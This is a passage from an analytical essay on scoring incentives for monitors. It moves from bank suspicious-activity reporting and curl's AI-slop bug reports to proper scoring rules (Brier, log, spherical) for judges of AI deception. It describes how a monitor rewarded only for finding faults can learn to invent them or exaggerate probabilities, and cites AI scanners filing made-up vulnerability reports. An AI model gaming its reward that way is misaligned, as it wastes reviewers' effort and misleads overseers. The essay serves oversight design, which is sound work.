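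These figures fit the model, but they are a few national totals from years when the law, the fines and investigators' priorities were all changing. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the policy advice as a starting point for debate.

Better data from Italy provide evidence against over-reporting. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure improves reporting until the fine becomes too high. But it does mean that a rise in reports is not by itself evidence of over-reporting.

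American institutions file far more reports now than in 2004, when Takáts's data show fewer than 700,000, although the law now covers more kinds of business. FinCEN (2026) counted 4.3 million reports in fiscal year 2022, and the number rose each year to 4.8 million in 2025. FinCEN also imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in 2025.

Nobody knows what share of those reports was justified. At most about 20,100 of the 2025 reports, or 0.4%, named subjects of the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists. This figure understates how much the reports are used, because other agencies read them and a report can become useful years later. Of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened that year, 88.6% had a main subject who already appeared in some bank filing, but only 11.7% of their investigations started from a filing. So these investigators use the filings more often as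 a database to search than as a reason to open an investigation.

The US government has started to reduce the pressure on banks to file suspicious activity reports. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance that, as Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains, banks need not file a report merely because a transaction is close to $10,000, the level at which a separate cash report becomes compulsory. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, banks are also no longer expected to document each decision not to file. That paperwork had made it more work not to file. In FinCEN's announcement (2025), Treasury under secretary John Hurley said reports should help law enforcement without "overwhelming the system with noise".

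In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, a rule to "fundamentally reform" banks' anti-money-laundering programs. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says supervisors would concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones. The rule was still a proposal on October 23, when Haque (2026) reported on the debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*. In Takáts's terms, fewer penalties for small lapses would lower the expected fine. FinCEN's summary of the proposal doesn't include the other half of the remedy, a fee per report.

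### curl and the end of its bug bounty

A bug bounty pays people for finding security flaws in software and usually charges them nothing for being wrong. One such program covered curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure*, by its founder, Daniel Stenberg. The bounty began in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programs. Researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, over 15% of reports were real, but in 2025 that share fell below 5%.

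Stenberg blames an explosion of "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written reports, and a decline in the quality of other reports, probably because AI had misled some of the people who wrote them too. Cheaper writing lowers the threshold c/R, which is the chance of being right that a report needs to pay off on average. The average confirmed vulnerability earned about $1,150, so a report that takes $150 worth of work needs at least a 13% chance of being right. If a chatbot can write it for $1, a chance of 0.1% is enough.

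Each report still occupied three or four of the seven members of curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, according to Stenberg. With one real vulnerability in every twenty reports, the team would spend at least 30 person-hours for each one it confirmed.

The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, because Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive for "submitting made up lies". People had often suggested charging a small fee per report, much as Takáts proposed for banks. Stenberg preferred to drop the reward, because handling international payments and refunds would create work and a fee would deter some people with real findings.

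In late February, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that reports had "dried out substantially", but noted that curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. Curl returned to HackerOne in March without paying for reports. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem, even though almost every report involved AI. Reports then rose to double the 2025 rate, and their quality was far better. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl was preparing to fix 22 vulnerabilities in a single release.

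So curl stopped getting the junk reports and still got useful ones, but it's hard to say how much of this came from ending the bounty, since AI tools were improving over the same months. The payments can't fully explain the junk reports, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties on HackerOne and saw no meaningful increase. Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of it, but doesn't know why curl suffered more than other projects.

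Overstated vulnerability reports also continued without a bounty. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reviewed 45 reports from an AI scanner. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

### Reputation points as a penalty

Bounty platforms penalize invalid reports in points instead of money. According to HackerOne's *Reputation* page, each researcher starts with 100 points. A valid report adds 7, an "informative" one (useful to know, but not a vulnerability) adds nothing, one marked "not applicable" subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. Researchers with low reputations can submit fewer reports, and those with high reputations can be invited to private programs.

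For someone who cares only about points, a report that will be either valid or not applicable is worth sending if 7q > 5(1 − q), which means q is above 42%. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, and with the largest bonus the threshold drops to 8%. If the worst likely result is "informative", the threshold is zero. Informative reports are common. In a count after six years of curl's bounty, Stenberg, posting as bagder, listed 520 reports, of which 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 were informative. The *Points Guide* of HackenProof, a rival platform, gives 2 points for an informative report.

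Points can't fall below zero, so a researcher who has none left can't lose any more. Researchers can also open a new account, which comes with 100 points, enough to cover the penalties for 20 reports marked not applicable. curl tried banning people who sent AI-written reports, but a banned user could create a new account the next day, according to LWN's report on a talk by Stenberg.

Some projects use reputation to limit who may report. Node.js requires a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of past report quality, though newcomers can still send a limited number of reports and others can contact the team directly. This gives reporters more reason to avoid a bad record, but the team can't know from the score whether the next report is right. Stenberg found the reputation system and the other available settings insufficient for curl. No experiment has compared similar programs with and without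 these penalties, so it is unclear how much they help elsewhere.

### From banks and bounty hunters to AI judges

The threshold c/(IF) applies to any judge whose behaviour adapts to a one-sided score. For an AI monitor, c is close to zero because flagging takes only a few more words, whereas a bank employee needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a suspicious activity report, according to figures Takáts cites. Under Takáts's condition, a penalty for misses alone, whatever its size, will therefore rarely produce both careful reading and selective flagging.

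The remedy is easier to apply to a monitor than to a bank or a bounty hunter, because the developer can subtract points from the monitor's score for each flag. In the running example, if every miss is discovered and loses the monitor 19 points, subtracting 0.95 points per flag sets the threshold at 0.05. The developer doesn't have to collect payments across borders, and the deduction doesn't drive away anyone with a real finding.

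Unlike Takáts's bank, which can only report or stay silent, a monitor can report a probability. Reviewers could then start with the most suspicious outputs, even if the monitor reported on all of them. But this works only if the score also penalizes false alarms. If it doesn't, for example because a team scores the monitor only on cases of confirmed deception, the monitor's best report is always p = 1, and reviewers can't tell which outputs to check first.

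Banks have a further reason to over-report that a trained monitor lacks. A bank that misses laundering faces legal liability, including possible criminal charges, and damage to its reputation, so its managers may file far more reports than the average fine would justify. A monitor has no assets or legal duties, and training changes its behaviour only through the rewards the developer chose. But a model rewarded only for finding faults can learn to invent them, even without fear or any intent to cheat. Human overseers are more like banks if they expect blame for missing a deception but not for raising a false alarm.

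Ending curl's bounty may have changed who sent reports as much as how carefully each person checked them, because bounty hunters can leave when the pay stops. Correcting a monitor's reward leaves the same monitor in place, and a habit of over-flagging that it learned in training can persist until further training removes it. But unlike a bounty hunter, a monitor can't escape a bad record by opening a new account, and the developer can run it again on the same output to see whether it gives the same answer.

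Over-reporting also helps the police, who can search millions of bank reports for information they would otherwise not have. An AI developer that keeps full logs of its AI's work doesn't get this benefit, because it can search those logs whether or not a monitor flagged anything, so an unjustified flag only adds to the reviewers' workload.

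## How proper scoring rules make honest reports pay

A seemingly fair way to fix a one-sided penalty is to count both kinds of mistake. Suppose a judge reports a probability p that an output is deceptive, and the developer pays it p if the output was deceptive and 1 − p if it was honest. A judge who says 90% then gets 0.9 for a deceptive output and 0.1 for an honest one. This reward equals 1 minus the absolute error, |y − p|, where y is 1 for a deceptive output and 0 for an honest one.

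In fact it encourages exaggeration. A judge with belief q who reports p can expect an average reward of

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

For any given q, this is a straight line in p. If q is below 0.5, the line slopes down, so the judge's best report is 0. If q is above 0.5, the best report is 1. An overseer who thinks an output has a 30% chance of being deceptive can expect a score of 0.58 for reporting 0.3 and 0.70 for reporting 0. The developer then learns only whether the judge's probability is above or below 50%, and nobody checks an output whose probability of deception is six times the decision threshold.

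*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) warns against this "linear score" despite its intuitive appeal. In a laboratory experiment by Bessler (1989), people forecast probabilities under a rule that, like the linear score, did not reward honesty. Over many rounds they learned to exploit this, as the theory predicts, although beginners sometimes missed the best strategy.

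### What "proper" means

The modern theory began with weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that forecasters could choose their forecasts to suit the scoring system, by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked for a score that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, John McCarthy was the first to clearly state the general condition for such a score, in 1956.

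Let S(p, y) be the reward for reporting p when the truth is y. A judge with belief q expects

qS(p, 1) + (1 − q)S(p, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected reward than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected reward.

To get honest probabilities, a developer needs a strictly proper rule. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because the judge earns the same amount whatever it reports. Scoring by accuracy has a similar flaw. Suppose a report above 0.5 counts as a flag, and the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A judge who believes the chance of deception is 30% can't do better than report 30%, but would do equally well by reporting 4% or 0.

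### The Brier score

The Brier score, written as a reward, is 1 − (y − p)². Squaring the error is all that separates it from the linear rule, and it is enough. The judge's expected reward is

1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = 1 − q + 2pq − p² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper, and misreporting worsens the expected score by exactly (p − q)².

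The term q(1 − q) is the loss an honest judge still incurs from uncertainty. It shrinks only if the judge finds evidence that moves q towards 0 or 1. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score therefore rewards careful reading as well as honesty.

Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the loss, and treats lower scores as better. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% every time 0.44. On the reward scale used here, these scores are 0.905, 0.79 and 0.78. Brier wrote that anyone who hoped to beat the system by putting down only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". The Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour forecasts, and some of the staff disliked it. Brier put this down partly to misunderstanding and partly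 to their disillusionment at how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

Most recent papers still treat scores as penalties, so a "good" Brier score in the literature is usually a low one.

### The log score and the spherical score

The log score pays ln p for a deceptive output and ln(1 − p) for an honest one. The best possible reward is 0, for a judge who was certain and right, and all others are negative. The expected reward is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to p is

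q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

This is positive while p is below q and negative once p is above it, so the expected reward peaks at p = q and nowhere else. The average cost of misreporting is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which information theorists call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The base of the logarithm changes only the units. The debate judges in the study by Michael and colleagues worked under a base-2 version. Anyone who fits a logistic regression, as Zhang and colleagues did with their probes, is also maximising a log score, apart from any penalty for large weights. Among public forecasting sites, Waghmare and Ziegel note, Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open the Brier score.

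The spherical score gives a reward of p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) for a deceptive output and (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) for an honest one. The proof that it is proper is geometric. If the belief is drawn as an arrow from the origin to the point (q, 1 − q), and the report as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p), the expected reward equals the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two. The reward is highest when the angle is zero. Since each pair of probabilities adds up to 1, this happens only when the report equals the belief.

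The table shows how three misreports change the average reward. The first comes from the hedging overseer in the opening section, and the other two from the exaggerating overseers.

| Belief and report | Linear | Brier | Spherical | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 30%, reports 4% | +0.1040 | −0.0676 | −0.0497 | −0.3834 |
| Believes 30%, reports 95% | −0.2600 | −0.4225 | −0.4252 | −1.5015 |
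| Believes 8%, reports 0% | +0.0672 | −0.0064 | −0.0035 | −∞ |

The columns use different units, so their scores can't be compared directly. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) puts the three proper rules on one scale by awarding 1 for certainty in the right answer and 0 for an even split. On that scale, a judge who gave a deceptive output a 1% chance of being deceptive gets −2.9 under the Brier score, −2.4 under the spherical score and −5.6 under the log score. A judge who gave it a 0% chance gets −3, −2.4 and minus infinity, so the two judges' Brier and spherical scores barely differ.

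### The curve behind every proper rule

All these rules have the same construction. Choose a convex function G, meaning a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and pay the judge

S(p, y) = G(p) + G′(p)(y − p),

where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. For the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p).

A graph shows why this works, with the probability of deception on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis. The Brier curve dips from a height of 1 at both ends to 0.75 in the middle. By reporting p, the judge chooses the tangent to the curve at p. The judge's reward is the height of that line at the right edge of the graph if the output turns out to be deceptive, and at the left edge if it turns out to be honest. For a report of 0.30, the line touches the curve at a height of 0.79 and has a slope of −0.4. It meets the left edge at 0.91 and the right edge at 0.51, which are the Brier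 rewards 1 − 0.3² and 1 − 0.7².

A judge who doesn't yet know the truth weighs the right edge by q and the left edge by 1 − q. The result is the height of the chosen line directly above q. Since a curve that bends upwards never dips below its tangents, no line can be higher than the curve at that point, and the line for p = q just reaches it. Any other report costs the judge the gap between curve and line:

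G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)(q − p).

The hedging overseer believes the probability is 0.30 but reports 0.04. At 0.30, the curve is at 0.79 and the line is at 0.7224, so the gap is 0.0676, as in the table.

Conversely, every proper rule has a convex function G. Under any rule, each possible report corresponds to a straight line, and if the rule is proper, an honest judge is always on the highest line available. The upper edge of these lines is a convex curve, which is G. McCarthy stated a version of this result, and L. J. Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous general form, which allows an infinite penalty only if the judge gave zero probability to what happened.

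The linear rule fails this test. An honest judge's expected reward under it is q² + (1 − q)², which is convex. But the line showing the expected reward for reporting p has only half the curve's slope at p. The line crosses the curve instead of touching it, so for some beliefs on one side of p, the judge expects a higher reward from reporting p than from reporting honestly.

Accuracy fails more mildly. Its curve is a V made of two straight lines that meet at 0.5, and every report below 0.5 picks the same line. Savage explained such cases by treating a scoring rule as a share in a business. Each line is the payoff from one possible action, and the report determines which action the business takes. If two beliefs call for the same action, the judge has no reason to distinguish them. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006) quotes this passage and much of Savage's other practical advice,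 with commentary in Japanese.

The log score's curve, p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and −0.69 at p = 0.5, and it becomes infinitely steep near 0 and 1. A small misreport lowers the expected score more where the curve bends more sharply. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, but the log curve bends about 25 times as sharply at 1% as at 50%. A developer can also shape the curve to reflect how serious misses and false alarms are.

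Developers can multiply all rewards in a proper rule by a positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the truth, without changing which report is best. They could therefore subtract from each reward what a lazy judge who always says 1% would get in the same case, so that such a judge gets 0.

Dividing by that judge's loss is riskier. Meteorologists do this when they compute a skill score, which is the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper. Suppose a developer calculates a separate Brier skill score for each output, using a 1% probability of deception as the reference forecast. The reference forecast's squared error is 0.9801 on a deceptive output and 0.0001 on an honest one. Dividing by it makes an error on an honest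 output count 9,801 times as much as the same error on a deceptive one. A judge who thinks an output is 30% likely to be deceptive then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.004%. The incentive to misreport shrinks if the developer computes one skill score for a large batch, because a single output then hardly affects the divisor. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

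### Scores in the running example

The table gives the average rewards in the running example for the lazy judges, a perfect judge who always reports the truth with certainty, and two versions of the diligent judge, 90 of whose 585 flags were right.

| Judge | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0000 | 0 |
| Diligent, reports 15.4% if flagged and 0.1% if not | 0.9914 | −0.033 |
| Always 1% | 0.9901 | −0.056 |
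| Always 0% | 0.9900 | −∞ |
| Diligent, reports 100% if flagged and 0% if not | 0.9495 | −∞ |
| Always 50% | 0.7500 | −0.693 |

The Brier score barely separates "always 0%" from "always 1%". Their average losses are 0.0100 and 0.0099, or totals of 100 and 99 points over all 10,000 outputs. The log score puts them infinitely far apart. A judge who always says 0% calls each of the 100 deceptions impossible, and a single such error makes the judge's average score minus infinity.

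The two rules also rank "always 0%" and "always 50%" in opposite orders. This isn't a flaw in either rule, since both put an honest judge ahead of a dishonest one with the same information. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. How often they do depends on the task. Bickel analysed five years of exams at Stanford, in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to the four possible answers to each question. Ranking the students by total Brier-type score instead of log score would have barely changed the order, with a correlation of 0.991. But no exam answer was as rare as deception is here, and the students knew that the log score would count.

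The diligent judge's flags are right 15.4% of the time. If it reports them as certain, its Brier reward falls below that of a judge who never reads anything. Reporting 15.4% instead puts it ahead of all the lazy judges without changing which outputs are above the decision threshold. But its lead over "always 1%" is only 0.0013, even though its flags cut the total loss from 1,900 to 685. The plain Brier score ranks the judges correctly but offers little extra reward for the work of finding rare deception.

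### Clipping

A developer can't use an infinite penalty to set an overseer's pay or train a monitor, and a monitor may incur one just by rounding a tiny probability to zero. Developers usually avoid this by clipping reports before computing the log score. They choose a small number ε, then replace any report below ε with ε and any report above 1 − ε with 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.001, the worst possible reward is ln 0.001, or −6.9, and the judge who always says 0% averages −0.070. With ε = 0.000001, that judge averages −0.138. With ε = 0.01, it averages −0.056, the same as the judge who always says 1%. The choice of ε largely determines the penalty for a false claim of certainty, so anyone who publishes log scores should state it.

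The clipped rule is still proper, but no longer strictly proper at the extremes. When ε is 0.001, a judge who thinks the probability of deception is 0.05% gets the same score for any report from 0 to 0.1%. This does little harm if ε is far below the decision threshold. If ε were above a threshold of 0.05, judges would have no reason to distinguish some outputs that deserve a check from others that don't.

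The developer should clip the report rather than the reward, because limiting the reward brings back the incentive to exaggerate, even though the two methods look almost identical. Suppose the developer leaves reports alone but limits the worst reward to −4.6, the value of ln 0.01. A judge who reports 0% then gets the full reward of 0 if the output is honest, and a penalty no worse than for reporting 1% if it is deceptive. Anyone who believes the probability of deception is below about 2.7% therefore does best to report 0%.

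### What the guarantee assumes

The proofs above are correct for any judge who meets four conditions, each of which can fail:

- The judge maximises its expected score. It may instead avoid risk, or care only about ranking above other judges.
- The judge has no other stake in the report. It may want to please someone, avoid blame or influence what happens to the output.
- Every report gets a score. People may check only the outputs that the judge flagged.
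- The label is right. The person or model that decides whether the output was deceptive may be wrong.

Even small outside incentives can distort reports, because the Brier score barely penalizes small misreports. A report that is one percentage point away from the overseer's actual belief lowers the expected score by 0.0001. Suppose an overseer who believes the probability of deception is q, and reports p, gets a side benefit of 0.1p from sounding alarmed. That benefit is at most a tenth of the difference between the best and worst Brier rewards. The expected total is highest at p = q + 0.05, so the overseer reports 5%, exactly the decision threshold, even for an output they are sure is honest.

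*Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model of AI oversight that uses a generalised spherical score. An AI agent reports how much better its information is than a public baseline. Honesty is the agent's best strategy however good its information is, but the loss from a small misreport grows only with the square of the misreport's size. Lovén restricts the result to agents that maximise their expected score, since other incentives can break the guarantee.

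Savage saw the problem of missing scores in the oil business. If a company drills for oil only when its geologist's forecast is encouraging, it never tests the discouraging forecasts. Savage proposed giving the geologist a small share of all the company's profits and losses, on the understanding that the company would use the geologist's probabilities in its decisions. The geologist would then want those probabilities to be right even for wells the company never drilled. But Savage conceded that a professional also has reasons "to appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy", of keeping the job, which complicates every use of proper scoring rules with experts.

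## Fitting the score to rare deception, unequal costs and effort

Even when all four conditions hold, the plain Brier score barely rewards a judge for finding rare deception. A developer can do better with a proper rule that rewards accuracy most where the judge's report changes what people do. To find where that happens, the developer has to quantify how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Payments for yes-or-no flags

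The decision threshold is the probability at which flagging an output and ignoring it have equal expected losses. For any pair of costs, it is

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

A false alarm cost of 1 and a miss cost of 19 give the threshold of 0.05. Elkan (2001) set out this reasoning for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and warned against cost tables that make no economic sense, which are easy to write by accident. Suppose a check costs 1 whether or not it finds anything, and unchecked deception costs 20. A miss then costs 19, not 20, because checking would have cost 1. The threshold is the cost of the check divided by the harm it prevents, or 1/20.

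The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because q already reflects it. If deception became ten times as common, the judge should report higher probabilities, but the developer should not change t.

A judge who can only flag or stay silent can be scored with a simple rule. A correct flag earns 1 − t points, a false flag loses t, and silence earns 0. If the judge believes the probability of deception is q, the expected score for flagging is q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t, so flagging scores better than silence only when q is above the threshold t.

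In the running example, a judge earns 0.95 for each correct flag and loses 0.05 for each false one. Flagging everything earns 95 and loses 495, for a total of −400. Perfect flagging earns 95, flagging nothing earns 0, and the diligent judge earns 60.75. Each total is one-twentieth of the loss the judge saves compared with flagging nothing, so the contract ranks judges exactly as the total loss does. The earlier remedy for one-sided penalties, which deducts 0.95 points per flag from a monitor that loses 19 for each miss, creates the same incentives on a scale 19 times as large.

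### Schervish's mix of thresholds

A flag under this contract is like a ticket that costs t and pays 1 if the output is deceptive. A probability report is like the highest price the judge would pay for the ticket. If the developer draws a price at random after hearing the report, and the judge buys the ticket whenever the price is below the report, a judge who reports more than q may pay more than the ticket is worth. One who reports less than q may miss a ticket priced below its worth.

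Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that under mild technical conditions every proper rule is a weighted mix of such two-way decisions, apart from amounts that don't depend on the report. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), Shuford and colleagues had studied a version of the result in 1966. Proper rules differ only in how much weight they give to each possible threshold, and a rule is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every range of thresholds.

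The calculation is short if one counts losses instead of rewards. Call a possible threshold u. A judge who reports p for a deceptive output misses it at every threshold above p, and each miss loses 1 − u. A judge who reports p for an honest output raises a false alarm at every threshold below p, and each one loses u. With a weight of 2 at every threshold, the totals are

∫ from p to 1 of 2(1 − u) du = (1 − p)² and ∫ from 0 to p of 2u du = p²,

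which are the squared errors in the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(u(1 − u)), the totals are

∫ from p to 1 of du/u = −ln p and ∫ from 0 to p of du/(1 − u) = −ln(1 − p),

which are the penalties in the log score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the Brier case and leaves the log case to the reader as an exercise. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the log case numerically in a betting game. For one method of averaging forecasts, the direct score and the weighted sum over thresholds both gave a shortfall of 0.0891 bits per round.

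The weight at each threshold is how sharply the curve G bends there. The Brier score's curve bends equally everywhere, so half its weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. The log score gives equal weight to equal ratios of odds, so thresholds with odds between 1:1,000 and 1:100 count as much as those between 1:10 and 1:1. Its weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, so a false claim of certainty receives an infinite penalty. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the log score for treating such a claim as "an unforgivable sin".

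These weights explain why the Brier score gives the diligent judge such a small lead over the lazy ones. The diligent judge honestly reports 15.4% for flagged outputs and 0.1% for the rest. Both this judge and one who always says 1% flag nothing at thresholds above 15.4% and everything at thresholds below 0.1%. Reading the outputs therefore helps only at thresholds between 0.1% and 15.4%, where the Brier score puts about 15% of its weight.

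A Murphy curve plots a judge's loss at every threshold. If one judge's curve is never above another's, that judge does at least as well under every proper rule, however the rule weights the thresholds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* applies this to forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The forecast from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, beat the Korean Space Weather Agency's at every threshold. But the ranking of the Korean forecast and one from Trinity College Dublin depended on the rule. The Korean forecast had the better Brier score (0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better) but an infinite log penalty.

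### Moving the weight to where decisions change

The yes-or-no contract puts all the weight on one threshold. A developer with two possible responses could divide the weight between two thresholds, for example reading an output at 5% and stopping the agent at 50%. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes the general scheme, in which a spike of weight at one threshold represents a single decision and a smooth weight represents a continuous range of decisions.

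The developer often knows the threshold only roughly. For this case, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose spreading the weight evenly over a plausible range of thresholds and putting none outside it. The developer computes this score by clipping each report to that range and taking the squared error. If the developer then subtracts the error that a perfect judge would have after the same clipping and divides by the width of the range, the result is proportional to the average loss over those thresholds.

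The table applies a range of 2% to 10% to the running example. At 2%, a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 10% it is 9 times as bad. The table shows how many more points each judge gets over all 10,000 outputs than a judge who always says 1%.

| Judge | Flag payment, t = 0.05 | Thresholds from 2% to 10% | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95 | 94 | 99 |
| Diligent, reports 15.4% or 0.1% | 60.75 | 54.9 | 12.9 |
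| Diligent, reports 100% or 0% | 60.75 | 54.9 | −406 |
| Always 0% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Always 100% | −400 | −500 | −9,801 |

A perfect judge gets nearly the same from each rule, but the diligent judge gets more than four times as much from the rules that concentrate on low thresholds. Those rules also reward it just as much when it reports its doubtful flags as certain.

Flores and colleagues tested their method on breast cancer. Guidelines often recommend the drug tamoxifen when a woman's estimated risk passes a threshold, but experts disagree on whether the threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The team compared four models, including one trained specifically around a 2% threshold. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. When the score covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it was the best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662, so a hospital that chose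 by the ordinary score would have rejected the model best suited to its decision.

This answered a 2017 complaint by the medical statisticians Assel and colleagues that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would consider. They preferred net benefit, which is true positives minus false positives, with the false positives weighted by t/(1 − t). Net benefit is the flag payment above divided by 1 − t, so both sides were using the same losses with different weights. *Cost Curves* (2006) quotes an older version of the complaint, that an average over all cost ratios is "worthless" if one already knows which side of a crossing point the real ratio is on.

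Few researchers choose their metric by how serious each kind of error is. Flores and colleagues had an AI model survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classification reported accuracy, the special case t = 0.5, which weights both kinds of error equally. Fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule.

The threshold formula assumes that people can act on every output above t. If reviewers have time for exactly 200 checks, flagging one output can push another off the list, so the value of a flag depends on the rest of the batch. Flores and colleagues recommend ranking metrics when checks are limited, such as precision among the top 200, or AUROC if the number of checks varies.

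### AUROC's hidden costs and the H-measure

AUROC is also a mix of threshold losses, but the judge's reports determine the weights. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated judge, AUROC equals 1 − L / (2π(1 − π)), where π is the base rate and L is the average loss from using each of the judge's reports in turn as the threshold.

For the diligent judge, the average loss is 0.001485 per output and the divisor is 0.0198, which gives the AUROC of 0.925 from the earlier table. But that average puts 94% of its weight on a threshold of 0.1%, 6% on 15.4%, and none on 5%. A judge with different reports would face different thresholds, so AUROC in effect assumes that the harm of a miss depends on the judge.

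Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same fixed weights for every judge. The standard choice is a Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at 50%. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) says that Hand recommended reporting a second version with weights based on the researcher's own view of the costs. For unequal classes, the paper proposes a skewed default distribution that peaks at the base rate. In the running example, this distribution would give thresholds below 10% about 19% of the weight, compared with 3% under Beta(2,2) and 10% under the Brier score.

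*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) calls Hand's assumptions about the distribution arbitrary. *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) summarises a finding by Flach and colleagues that AUROC does treat all cost ratios equally if one averages over a suitable spread of thresholds instead of assuming the best one each time. This answers the charge that AUROC is incoherent, but it does little to help a developer who knows that misses are far worse than false alarms and intends to set the threshold accordingly.

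*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the H-measure as an independent rediscovery of proper scoring rules. However, the H-measure starts from the judge's ranking and finds the best cut-off for each cost ratio afterwards, so a judge who divides every probability by ten keeps the same H-measure and the same AUROC. The H-measure can help compare detectors by cost, but it can't reward a judge with a stake in the score for reporting honest probabilities.

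### Paying a judge to look

So far, we have assumed that the judge forms its belief without effort, but an overseer has to read a long record and a monitor has to use computation. When 1% of outputs are deceptive, a perfect judge does only 0.0099 better per output on average under the Brier score than a judge who reads nothing and always reports a 1% chance of deception. If the score sets a bonus between $0 and $1 per output, perfect judgment raises the average bonus by about one cent.

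In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu look for the rule that makes this gap as large as possible. They assume that the score must stay between 0 and 1, that the judge either looks or doesn't, and that the developer knows the base rate. The best rule puts all its weight on a single threshold, the base rate, and depends on nothing else, not even how informative the outputs are.

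For a perfect judge in the running example, the best rule raises the gap from 0.0099 to only 0.0100. No rule with the same limits could do more, because a judge who always reports 0% matches the perfect judge's score on the 9,900 honest outputs and scores at most 1 point lower on each of the other 100, an average of at most 0.0100 per output.

The choice of rule matters much more for an imperfect judge. Under the best rule, a correct flag adds 1 point and a false one subtracts 1/99. Over the 10,000 outputs, the diligent judge gains 90 points from correct flags and loses 5 from false ones, for a total of 85, compared with 12.9 under the Brier score. The gap between the rules can be far wider when evidence is weak. Suppose half of all outputs are deceptive, and reading one moves the judge's belief to 49% or 51%. Reading then raises the judge's expected score by 0.01 under the best rule and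 by 0.0001 under the Brier score.

But the rule that most rewards judges for reading outputs sets the threshold for flagging too low. It rewards a flag on an output that is 3% likely to be deceptive, although checking that output costs more than it saves. Raising the threshold to 5% makes flagged outputs worth checking. If the score can still vary by at most 1 per output, this change reduces the diligent judge's reward from 85 to 64, which weakens the incentive to read by about a quarter.

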